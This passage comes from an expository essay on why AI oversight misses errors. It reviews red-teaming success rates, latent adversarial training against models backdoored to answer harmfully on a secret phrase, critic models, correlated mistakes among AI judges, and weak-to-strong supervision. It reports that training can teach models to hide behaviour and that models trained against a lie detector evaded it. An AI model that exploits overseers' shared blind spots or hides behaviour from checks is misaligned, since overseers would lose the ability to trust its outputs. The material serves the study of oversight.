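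More capable testers succeeded more often. Success against a target fell quickly once the target's exam score passed that of the tester. For a tester with score a and a target with score t, the researchers define the capability gap as

gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t)),

which is positive when the tester is more capable. If p is the share of harmful requests on which the tester succeeds, the typical relationship across targets was

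log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

Panfilov and colleagues used this formula to forecast how well a human tester would do, assuming a score of 89.8% on the exam. The table shows the formula's results for four targets.

| Target's exam score | Predicted success of the human tester |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The strongest AI tester in the study scored only about 62%, so the forecast extrapolates a long way. Models have also advanced well beyond the most capable target, OpenAI's o3. But the direction of the trend implies that, as models improve, a red team of fixed ability will supply fewer and fewer failures for corrective training.

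A success rate of 0.7% might mean that the target has few failures left, or that it has many the tester can't find. The pairings show that the second explanation is often at least partly right, because stronger testers got harmful responses from targets that had resisted weaker ones.

The limit in these tests was the testers' ability to provoke a failure, because most people can tell whether a model has complied with a plainly harmful request, just as they can recognize an injury in a story. When the researchers kept two testers fixed and varied the model that gave them feedback, the chance that at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded hardly changed. A better judge mainly helped pick out the most promising attempt. For a subtle research error, the overseer's judgment might well become the limit again.

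General ability is only a rough guide, though. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of how their developers had trained them for safety. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Testers' success also correlated more closely with their scores on social-science questions than on science and engineering, and the researchers suspect that persuasiveness and insight into people matter. People can also apply what they learn from one failure to the next, which the four automated methods could not do. Panfilov and colleagues note that human testers have discovered strategies that automated systems don't come up with on their own, and that automated search finds inputs that people tend to miss.

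### How far automation widens the search

The usual case for automation starts from the limits of human testers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) points out that skilled people are expensive and slow, and that they may overlook whole lines of attack. An automated tester can make far more attempts, which raises n in the formula, but it is less clear that it raises s for the failures people seldom provoke.

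*AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes an automated red team for AI agents and sorts its successful attacks into a grid of risk categories and strategies. The system kept filling new cells as it generated more attacks, which is encouraging, but the grid measures progress only through the categories its designers thought of. A kind of failure they didn't think of has no cell, so even a full grid wouldn't reveal that it was missing.

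Ziegler and colleagues had tried to train a language model to attack their classifier, without much success, partly because the passages it wrote lacked variety and partly because they had no automatic way to tell which passages really contained injuries. They reasoned that if the attacking model had been better at this than the classifier, they could have used it to build a better classifier. An automated red team therefore still needs an overseer that is more reliable than the model under attack.

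Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of variety. The experiment trained two models in alternation, an attacker that earned a reward for each harmful response and a defender that learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the average distance between attacks aimed at the same harmful behavior. Dividing this by the figure for the untrained attacker gives the share of variety that remains:

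retention = (average distance after training) / (average distance before training).

After 12 rounds, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three separate runs. Over the same period, the attacker's success rate on its first try against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have thought the red team was improving steadily, even though its coverage was shrinking. The cause is probably the same feedback loop that can make accepted errors spread. Attacks that already work earn more reward, so the attacker produces more of them.

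In two of the three runs, attack variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original level, then fell. The models were small, and the evaluation covered only 26 harmful behaviors. Tava argues that less varied attacks give the defender a narrower range of failures to learn from. This seems likely, but retention measures only the attacks, so it doesn't directly show what the defender learned.

Red-teaming instructions also limit what testers search for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). Some instructions asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories. The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them to name different harms at different levels of detail, and gave each version to the same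 AI attacker, collecting 22,500 attacks on five models.

Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31). More detail had no consistent effect.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad description | Narrower description | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
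| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

A red team may report few physical harms because of the model or because of how the request was worded. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't rule out harms it never asked testers to look for. They used an AI attacker and a single AI judge, so human testers might respond differently to the same instructions. But the behavior of the contractors who looked for injuries suggests that people can be just as sensitive to what a task rewards.

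Testers can also look for the right harms but have the wrong users in mind. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automated testers find more vulnerabilities than humans on several benchmarks, faster and at lower cost. But it warns of a "threat-model coverage gap" between the population the testers had in mind and the one that will use the system. It compares this gap to clinical trials that excluded women. Such a trial could be sound for its participants and still give no information about anyone else, and running it faster wouldn't have helped.

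### Training without the triggering input

Even when testers find the inputs that trigger a behavior, training against them has sometimes taught a model to hide the behavior instead of removing it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes one such experiment. This problem and the difficulty of finding the inputs in the first place have led researchers to look for methods that don't depend on finding particular inputs.

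Latent adversarial training is one of these methods. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Many different inputs can produce similar activations, because activations represent features of the input, such as the presence of a weapon, more compactly than words do. Activations that cause a failure may therefore be easier to find than a sentence that produces them.

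Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns these into an output. If y is the correct output and the loss L measures how far the model's output is from it, training looks for parameters that minimize

the sum, over all examples, of the largest value of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

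Here δ is a change to the activations, and ε limits its size. In each step, the training program searches for the small change that damages the output most, then adjusts the model to give the correct output despite that change. For the injury classifier, this would mean changing the activations for an injurious passage to make the classifier miss the injury, then training it to detect the injury anyway. Nobody has to write a passage that causes the same error.

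Some of these changes don't correspond to any possible input, so the model also learns to resist states it will never be in. This is a drawback, but it is also why the method might cover failures that no tester has found.

Latent training has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial training on image recognition, using 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. Latent training improved a combined score for robustness and ordinary accuracy by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On Ziegler and colleagues' injury data, its advantage was only 1.1%. Neither method trained on rewritten text there, and ordinary adversarial training instead made small changes to the model's numerical representation of the words. Casper and colleagues also planted hidden responses to certain keywords in a language model and tried to remove them without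 using the keywords. Latent training did better on one dataset and ordinary adversarial training on another, and some versions of both left the hidden responses more firmly in place.

A later version targets a particular kind of failure. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) pair each prompt with a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ. They search for the change δ that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), which pushes the model towards the bad answer, then train the model to give the good answer despite this change.

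Researchers tested latent adversarial training on five models that others had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared. Their training data was a general collection of harmless and harmful responses, without the phrase or the harmful answers it triggered. On a scale where higher is safer, one model's average score with the phrase present was −12.9 at first. Ordinary preference training raised it to −8.7, and adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7. The method also helped against attacks by users. The most effective of six kinds of attack on a Llama 3 model originally succeeded 48.8% of the time. The highest success rate was 14.3% after ordinary training to refuse harmful requests, and 6.8% with latent adversarial training.

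These gains don't prove that the underlying capability is gone. Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method to make models forget hazardous knowledge, then tested how easily it came back. A small amount of retraining closed 59.9% of the gap between the treated model and the original, compared with 74.7% for models treated without the latent method. The researchers still got harmful answers from their Llama 3 model by hand. All their models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the method needed careful tuning.

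Developers who use this targeted version need to know what a failure looks like, but not what triggers it. The secret-phrase experiment worked because the researchers knew roughly what kind of answer the phrase produced and had a collection of similar ones. Somebody had to recognize those answers as harmful first, so a kind of answer that nobody has noticed is wrong won't be in the collection.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) loosens this requirement. Earlier work of this type used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples, whereas this method uses 66 statements about personality traits and mentions no harms. Developers describe the traits the model should have and rely on it to generalize to harms they haven't listed, but they still have to decide which responses fit those traits.

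The untargeted version doesn't need examples of bad behavior either, but it treats every answer y in its data as correct. If the overseer approved an answer without noticing an invented citation, the program will look for internal changes that stop the model from giving that answer, and train the model to give it despite those changes.

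## Critics and AI overseers: which misses they recover and which they share

Latent adversarial training can make a model resist failures that no tester provoked, but it doesn't help an overseer notice that an approved citation is invented. Developers train critics to point out such errors, usually to help a human rater. They also use models as overseers, with no person reading the output. Both can catch errors that people miss. But critics learn largely from human judgments, and AI overseers learn from much the same text as the models they check, so both are likely to miss some of the same errors as those people and models.

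### Learning to criticize

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI language models trained to summarize one aspect of a passage and to critique such summaries. One passage is about a quiet king who does every job himself, and its last words reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected this to a video game.

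In the first round of training, people wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Next, they marked whether the model's own summaries had flaws and wrote critiques of the flawed ones, again for the model to imitate. Finally, they judged whether the model's critiques were helpful.

Training a critic on human feedback is partly circular, because developers want it to catch flaws that raters overlook, yet raters write the critiques it imitates and judge the ones it produces. If the critic and the rater both miss a flaw, the critique looks complete. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written.

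A critic trained on human ratings can still learn to catch flaws that the raters miss, because confirming a flaw usually takes less skill and time than finding it. For example, if a rater skims past the word "Minecraft" and a critique points it out, the rater can check the critique in seconds. Raters can therefore reward true criticisms that they wouldn't have thought of themselves, but they can't penalize a critic for leaving out a flaw that they also missed.

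To measure how often people miss flaws, the researchers asked labelers to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and to record the flaw. Other labelers then looked for problems, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. They found the recorded flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques, so even with help they missed more than half. The summary's author judged 73% of their criticisms valid when they worked alone and 71% when they had help, so they weren't just accepting the model's suggestions. But their instructions were to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and the critiques may have helped mainly by covering text they skipped.

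A critic may also partly detect a flaw but fail to put it into words. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's estimate of the chance that each summary contained a flaw. In the second, a person judged how serious the problem raised in a critique of each summary was, and the summary with the milder problem won. Both methods did better than random choice, but the model's estimates did better than the critiques, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the models grew larger.

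The researchers call this margin the gap between discriminating and critiquing. They infer that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out. That is plausible but uncertain, because a model can score a summary correctly for reasons unrelated to the flaw, such as recognizing the style of a labeler whose summaries often have problems. The critiques did better than the score on two artificial tasks, addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Human judgments set the standard for a good summary, so a flaw that every labeler overlooked couldn't affect the comparison.

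### Bugs planted on purpose

The best-known critic is CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained at OpenAI to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They dealt with the circularity by paying contractors to plant errors in the code.

A contractor inserted a subtle bug into a ChatGPT answer that was mostly Python code, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least once. The contractor then ranked four critiques of the code, three written by models and one assembled from their own description of the bug. They rated each critique overall and on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it included trivial complaints or invented bugs. A reward model learned to predict the overall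 rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that scored well.

A contractor who planted a bug in code can tell when a critique misses it, even if they would never have found that bug in somebody else's code. With ordinary code, a critique that overlooks a bug can look as complete as a critique of code that has no bugs. Contractors agreed with each other more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about its other qualities. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without planted bugs, the critics did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that noisier comparisons produced a worse reward model.

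"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on "human-detected" bugs, which ChatGPT had produced by itself and a rater had already noticed. Bugs that ChatGPT produced and no rater noticed matter most for blind spots, but nobody can collect them directly.

| | Planted bugs | Human-detected bugs | Bugs no rater has noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who introduced the bug | A contractor | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
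| How the researchers know about it | The contractor recorded it | A rater reported it | They don't |
| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier | Unknown |
| Resembles the model's usual errors | Less | More | Yes |

Human-detected bugs are realistic, but they exclude any bug that raters always miss, so a critic could catch every bug in this group without catching any that humans miss. Planted bugs can be harder to detect, but someone has to think of them first, so contractors are unlikely to plant a bug that depends on a library they have never used. Planted bugs may also differ from the model's natural errors.

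This difference affected the critic. McAleese and colleagues report that the version trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. Like the models it reviewed, it had acquired gaps from its own corrective data.

CriticGPT still caught many more planted bugs than people did. The human reviewers, who came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute most of the difference to shorter human reviews, followed by missing knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. The critic therefore probably added mainly thoroughness. On human-detected bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

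### Rechecking answers rated flawless

The most direct evidence that a critic can recover accepted errors comes from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers that one rater had called flawless. The critic had been trained on code, but most of these answers didn't involve code. Whenever it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless.

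The 24% applies only to answers in which the critic reported a problem, whereas the 6% applies to flawless-rated answers in general, so the difference doesn't mean that the critic found four times as many errors. A second rater who rereads 1,000 flawless-rated answers downgrades about 60. If the critic reports problems in 250 of those answers, reviewers also downgrade 60, so they read only a quarter as many answers but find no more errors. If it reports problems in 500, they downgrade 120.

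The 24% may also combine two effects, since the critic may have picked out worse answers and its critiques may have helped people see what was wrong with them. Researchers could separate these effects by having people review the same selected answers without the critiques. Some downgrades may also have been mistakes, since a reviewer who missed a flaw the first time might also believe a false criticism. Saunders and colleagues had warned that misleading critiques of good answers may look the same as good critiques of bad ones.

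Nevertheless, the experiment shows that reviewers overturned many approvals in a production dataset when they rechecked them with a critic's help. Its main limitation is that reviewers didn't recheck the answers in which the critic reported no problem. Answers with errors that both the first rater and the critic missed therefore stayed in the data, rated flawless.

McAleese and colleagues got a less encouraging result on hard programming problems. They showed contractors two solutions, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave the contractors no significant help. The researchers suspect this is because they sampled many solutions to find a suitable pair but used only one critique per solution. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so a current critic might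 do much better on the same problems, but the models that write the solutions have improved too.

The critic could produce longer or shorter critiques. When in use, it generated 28 candidates, and a program selected the one with the highest value of

reward model score + k × number of passages criticized.

Making the critic favor longer critiques catches more real bugs but also produces more trivial complaints and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training. People who edited the critic's suggestions invented fewer bugs than the critic alone and were about as thorough.

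A critic that invents bugs can cancel the benefit of the real ones it finds. Suppose raters approve half of the wrong answers (a = 0.5) and reject no correct ones (b = 0). The gap between the approval rates for correct and wrong answers, J = 1 − a − b, is then 0.5. A critic that exposes 60% of the errors the raters missed lowers a to 0.2. If it also causes them to reject 30% of correct answers, b rises to 0.3 and J is still 0.5.

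Accepting some invented bugs in exchange for catching more real ones could be worthwhile if the real bugs belonged to a blind spot and the invented ones were random. But a critic that always objects to a particular safe way of writing code would teach the model to avoid it. McAleese and colleagues similarly caution that critics may introduce new consistent biases into the labels. They didn't train a model on critic-assisted ratings to see whether its code improved, because a full comparison would have been too expensive.

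### Rewards for finding flaws

Researchers now train critics to review entire scientific papers, where there may be no planted error to provide a known answer. *PaperCritic* (2026) describes a critic that learns by reinforcement learning to maximize

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision measures whether its criticisms are sound and substantial, according to other models. Recall measures how many points on a reference list it reproduces.

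Recall counts only the points on the reference list. Suppose the list has four points, and the critic makes four sound criticisms that match three of them. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its reward is 0.86. If it adds a sound criticism that isn't on the list, it gains nothing, because the reward stays at 0.86. If the grading model wrongly marks this criticism as unsound, precision falls to 0.8 and the reward to 0.77.

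The graders seem reasonable on points that people can assess. *PaperCritic* reports, for 226 review points from seven papers, an agreement score of 0.624 between the model and human experts and 0.597 between the experts themselves. But this comparison can't show how the graders treat a valid point that experts wouldn't understand.

AI graders can also be slightly too generous. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) checked a panel of models that judged whether reviews had identified planted errors. On one astrophysics paper, a human annotator agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel credited a review with finding an error and the annotator didn't. The sample is tiny, and the annotator could have been wrong, but if developers use the verdicts as rewards, mistakes in this direction could teach a critic to write comments that are just close enough to earn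 credit.

A correct criticism helps training only if it affects the reward. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted wrong numbers in 60 papers and asked language models to review them. The reviews quoted the wrong numbers, but five such errors lowered the overall score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Training a writing model on that score would do little to correct these errors, even though the reviews quoted them. Similarly, OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

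### When two overseers make the same mistakes

A second overseer's average catch rate is a poor guide to how many errors it will add. If the first overseer catches a share c of errors, and the second catches a share r of the errors the first missed, together they catch

c + (1 − c) × r.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the overseer approved 105 errors, 10 of kind A and 95 of kind B. We could add one of two critics, each of which catches a fixed share of each kind of error, whether or not the overseer caught it.

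| | Critic resembling the overseer | Critic with different strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for A errors | 95% | 10% |
| Catch rate for B errors | 5% | 60% |
| Average catch rate | 50% | 35% |
| A errors recovered | 9.5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| B errors recovered | 4.75 of 95 | 57 of 95 |
| Total recovered | about 14 | 58 |

The critic with the lower overall catch rate recovers four times as many of the accepted errors, because most of them are the kind it is good at catching. A developer who chose a critic by overall catch rate would therefore choose the one that recovers fewer of these errors.

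Language models often resemble each other in this way. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement won't do, because two highly accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

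similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The result is 0 for models that agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 for models that always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, so two models that only slightly prefer different answers aren't counted as being in complete disagreement.

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each is right 80% of the time. Unrelated models would both be right on 64% of questions. They would both be wrong on 4% and would choose the same wrong option a third of the time, so their expected agreement is

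0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.653.

Suppose the actual models are both right on 72% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 8%. Their observed agreement is 0.80, and their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

If one model oversees the other by approving any answer that matches its own, it approves 8 of every 20 wrong answers and catches the other 60%. An unrelated model of the same accuracy would catch about 93%, so the overlap in errors reduces the catch rate by about a third.

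Goel and colleagues found that real AI judges also favor models that resemble them. They had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). Across families too, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

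The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. This suggests that an overseer from another company may be less independent than it seems. But the evidence is correlational, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, where any model can choose the same plausible wrong answer, whereas a model writing a whole program can go wrong in many more ways.

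### Eight reviewers and the weaknesses they omitted

Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested a more varied panel in December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), they had eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The eight models' combined reviews still omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named.

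Eight independent reviews would together omit 33 to 47% of the weaknesses only if each missed 87 to 91% of them. If each found a quarter, together they would omit about 10%, since 0.75 to the eighth power is 0.10. This calculation treats every weakness as equally easy to find, but some are harder than others for any reviewer, and a reviewer's personal preference may not be a weakness at all.

Human reviewers disagree a lot too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that a GPT review covered more of the pooled human concerns than one human reviewer covered of the other reviewers' concerns. Most of the difference came from length, because GPT raised a median of 36 concerns and people raised 11. After adjustment for length, GPT's coverage was about the same as a person's. Wei and colleagues found that adding more AI reviewers didn't close the gap, but the omissions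 in their study don't show that a person would do better than an AI reviewer.

Other recent comparisons favor the models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured how well one reviewer's rating predicts the average of two others. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's ratings correlated at 0.44 with that average and a single human reviewer's at 0.23, although the uncertainty was large enough that the true difference could be close to zero. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, selected unusually good human reviews, and the AI review still ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw that GPT-4 could identify.

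These results are consistent with each other if AI reviewers are individually strong but tend to miss the same things. A review scores well on rankings and correlations by being better than another or closer to the consensus, so these measures give little information about flaws that both reviews overlooked. Newsroom America reports that the eight-model panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, which is useful but far short of eight independent opinions.

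After reading each other's reviews, the models gave more similar ratings, but these were no closer to the human ones. Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. In one case, they unanimously recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected. The conference could have been wrong, but a developer who took unanimity as a sign of safety would have had no reason to check the decision.

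In their main measure of omissions, Wei and colleagues gave no credit for valid weaknesses that only the AI reviewers noticed. The study therefore measures which human-recognized flaws the panel missed, not how many flaws a mixed group of people and models would catch. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers often emphasize different problems. Models were especially likely to criticize weak comparisons with existing methods, and people to ask about computing costs.

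### A model reading its own mistakes

The most readily available AI overseer is usually the model that wrote the answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that a model may leave an error in its own answer even when it would correct the same error in a user's message. In the simplest example, a model that has just written that 1 + 1 is 3 ends its answer there, but if a user writes the same thing, the model explains that the sum is 2.

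Tsui planted identical errors in both places and calculated

self-correction blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

A value of 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own answer, and 0 means that it recovers from its own errors as often as from a user's. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that didn't produce extended reasoning before answering. These models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of the errors, because they corrected them when they came from a user.

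Training data probably explain much of the gap. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of training examples. The typical example from ordinary instruction data contained none, because people usually write and prefer polished answers. In two large collections generated by reasoning models, the median was 30 to 170 per example. A model trained on ordinary instruction data therefore learns what a finished answer looks like but gets few examples of noticing a mistake partway through.

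Two experiments support this explanation. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Tsui also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On one set of mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model reached the right answer 36.3% of the time after its own error and 55.6% of the time after a user's error, so its blind spot was about 35% (1 − 0.363/0.556), down from 97% before fine-tuning. Few of the training examples involved mathematics, which suggests that the model learned to correct errors in general. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot of this type.

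But Tsui had planted those errors, and the 2026 revision of the paper also examines mistakes that models made themselves. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these when they were presented as someone else's (an r of roughly 0.04 to 0.11 in the earlier formula). They might have caught more if the prompt had asked them to look for errors. Still, the results suggest that a fresh copy of a model may recover only a small share of the model's natural mistakes. The models may have missed the rest because they lacked the necessary knowledge, which a new conversation doesn't supply.

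Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical account of Tsui's findings. Let ρ measure how much an error grows as the model continues writing. They argue that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" restores correction if its effect κ is greater than

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

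This condition can't explain the findings. When ρ is at least 1, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect should be enough. Yet Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait", and even "Wait" left part of the blind spot in place.

### Judging research on AI safety

Research proposals, unlike code and arithmetic, usually have no answer that somebody can check, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that human approval will go systematically wrong in such cases. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested AI judges on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. For each pair, a model had to choose the proposal that experts had labelled as better. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people.

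With 92 pairs, a score of 60% is about 55 correct choices. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often, so the result is weak evidence that any of the models could judge the proposals at all. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance and one below it.

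These models are far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, so greater ability there evidently doesn't guarantee better judgment of research. An overseer that chooses at random adds noise to the corrective data. One that reliably preferred the proposals experts considered worse would push training in the wrong direction, although a score below chance on so few pairs could also be bad luck. The experts' labels may also be wrong, so a disagreement between models and experts doesn't by itself show which of them has the blind spot.

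### Choosing an overseer that adds something

An AI overseer is most clearly useful for outputs that nobody would otherwise read. If people judge one output in a thousand and a model judges all of them, the model doesn't need different strengths from theirs to catch more errors. Among the outputs people never see, the share of errors it recovers is its own catch rate. A critic that checks more thoroughly than a rater can also catch errors the rater missed through inattention, even if it learned everything it knows from that rater.

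To catch errors that another overseer misses, a critic needs different evidence or abilities. A program that recalculates a paper's numbers can catch errors that every reader takes on trust, and the subtitle of *PaperAnchor* recommends this kind of check. A model that knows an obscure software library can catch a bug that most contractors can't. A second model trained on similar data, with access to the same log and no additional tools, is more likely to repeat the first model's approvals.

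People and models may still complement each other. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared their accuracy across 19 types of question and found that the types people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the exam's designers wrote all the questions to make models fail and tested people and models on different sets of questions. If the pattern holds for judging as well as answering, replacing human raters with a more accurate model could create new blind spots while removing old ones. Human raters working alongside the model would still catch the errors that only people notice.

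If a rater reads the critic's opinion before judging an output, their agreement is no longer independent evidence, and the rater may stop looking once the critic has listed a few problems. Wei and colleagues' models became more alike after reading each other's reviews, but no more accurate. Collecting separate judgments before any discussion at least preserves the disagreements, which can direct people to outputs that need a closer look.

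A second overseer can also lose its advantage once developers train a model against it. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having a language model rewrite a paper can significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. A writing model rewarded by such reviewers could learn the same style, and all reviewers that favor that style would then give it higher scores. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector had a similar problem with the model trained against it. A critic that now recovers 58 of 105 accepted errors may recover far fewer from a model trained against it for thousands of steps.

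## When correcting caught errors also corrects uncaught ones

Corrective training can fix errors that nobody caught, even without a better overseer, because models generalize. A correction to one output can change a model's behavior on outputs that no overseer judged. If developers train a model to stop inventing citations in short answers, it may also stop inventing them in long answers, where raters overlook them. Tsui's fine-tuned model similarly learned to correct its mathematical mistakes from examples that mostly involved other subjects.

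The most serious objection to the idea that training leaves missed errors in place is that correcting caught errors can also correct missed ones. Whether this happens in a particular case depends on what the model learns from the overseer's verdicts. In the worked example of 1,000 outputs, the overseer caught most errors of kind A and few of kind B. Two rules could roughly explain its verdicts. The rule "flag every error" disagrees with 105 of them. The rule "flag only A errors" disagrees with 15, which are the ten approved A errors and the five flagged B errors. The second rule fits better, so a model that knew nothing except the verdicts would learn it. But a model that could already tell right answers from wrong ones might learn the first rule anyway, if it found that distinction easier than the one between A and B.

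### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far prior knowledge can make up for bad labels. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the human. They trained this weak supervisor on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. To find the student's ceiling, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success is

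performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy. A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as if every label had been correct.

In one experiment, an old image classifier called AlexNet labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A student model built on a newer vision model reached 64.2% after training on those labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. Although more than two in five of AlexNet's labels were wrong, the student trained on them closed 7.6 points, or 42%, of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the student trained on correct labels.

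The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

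The last task is closest to real corrective training and had the worst results. It also used human preferences as the correct labels, so an error that human raters liked would have counted as a good answer. The experiment could therefore test whether a student overcame a small model's mistakes, but not whether it overcame mistakes made by the human raters.

Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks by adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, including ones that contradict the supervisor. Typical recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between student and supervisor was largest. This works when the student's own predictions are better than the supervisor's. If both have learned the same error, the extra term will reinforce it.

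The measure is an average, so it doesn't show which errors the student avoided. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time, half of its errors are random and half are in a blind spot, and the ceiling is 100%. A student that avoided all the random errors but copied all the ones in the blind spot would be 90% accurate, and would have recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

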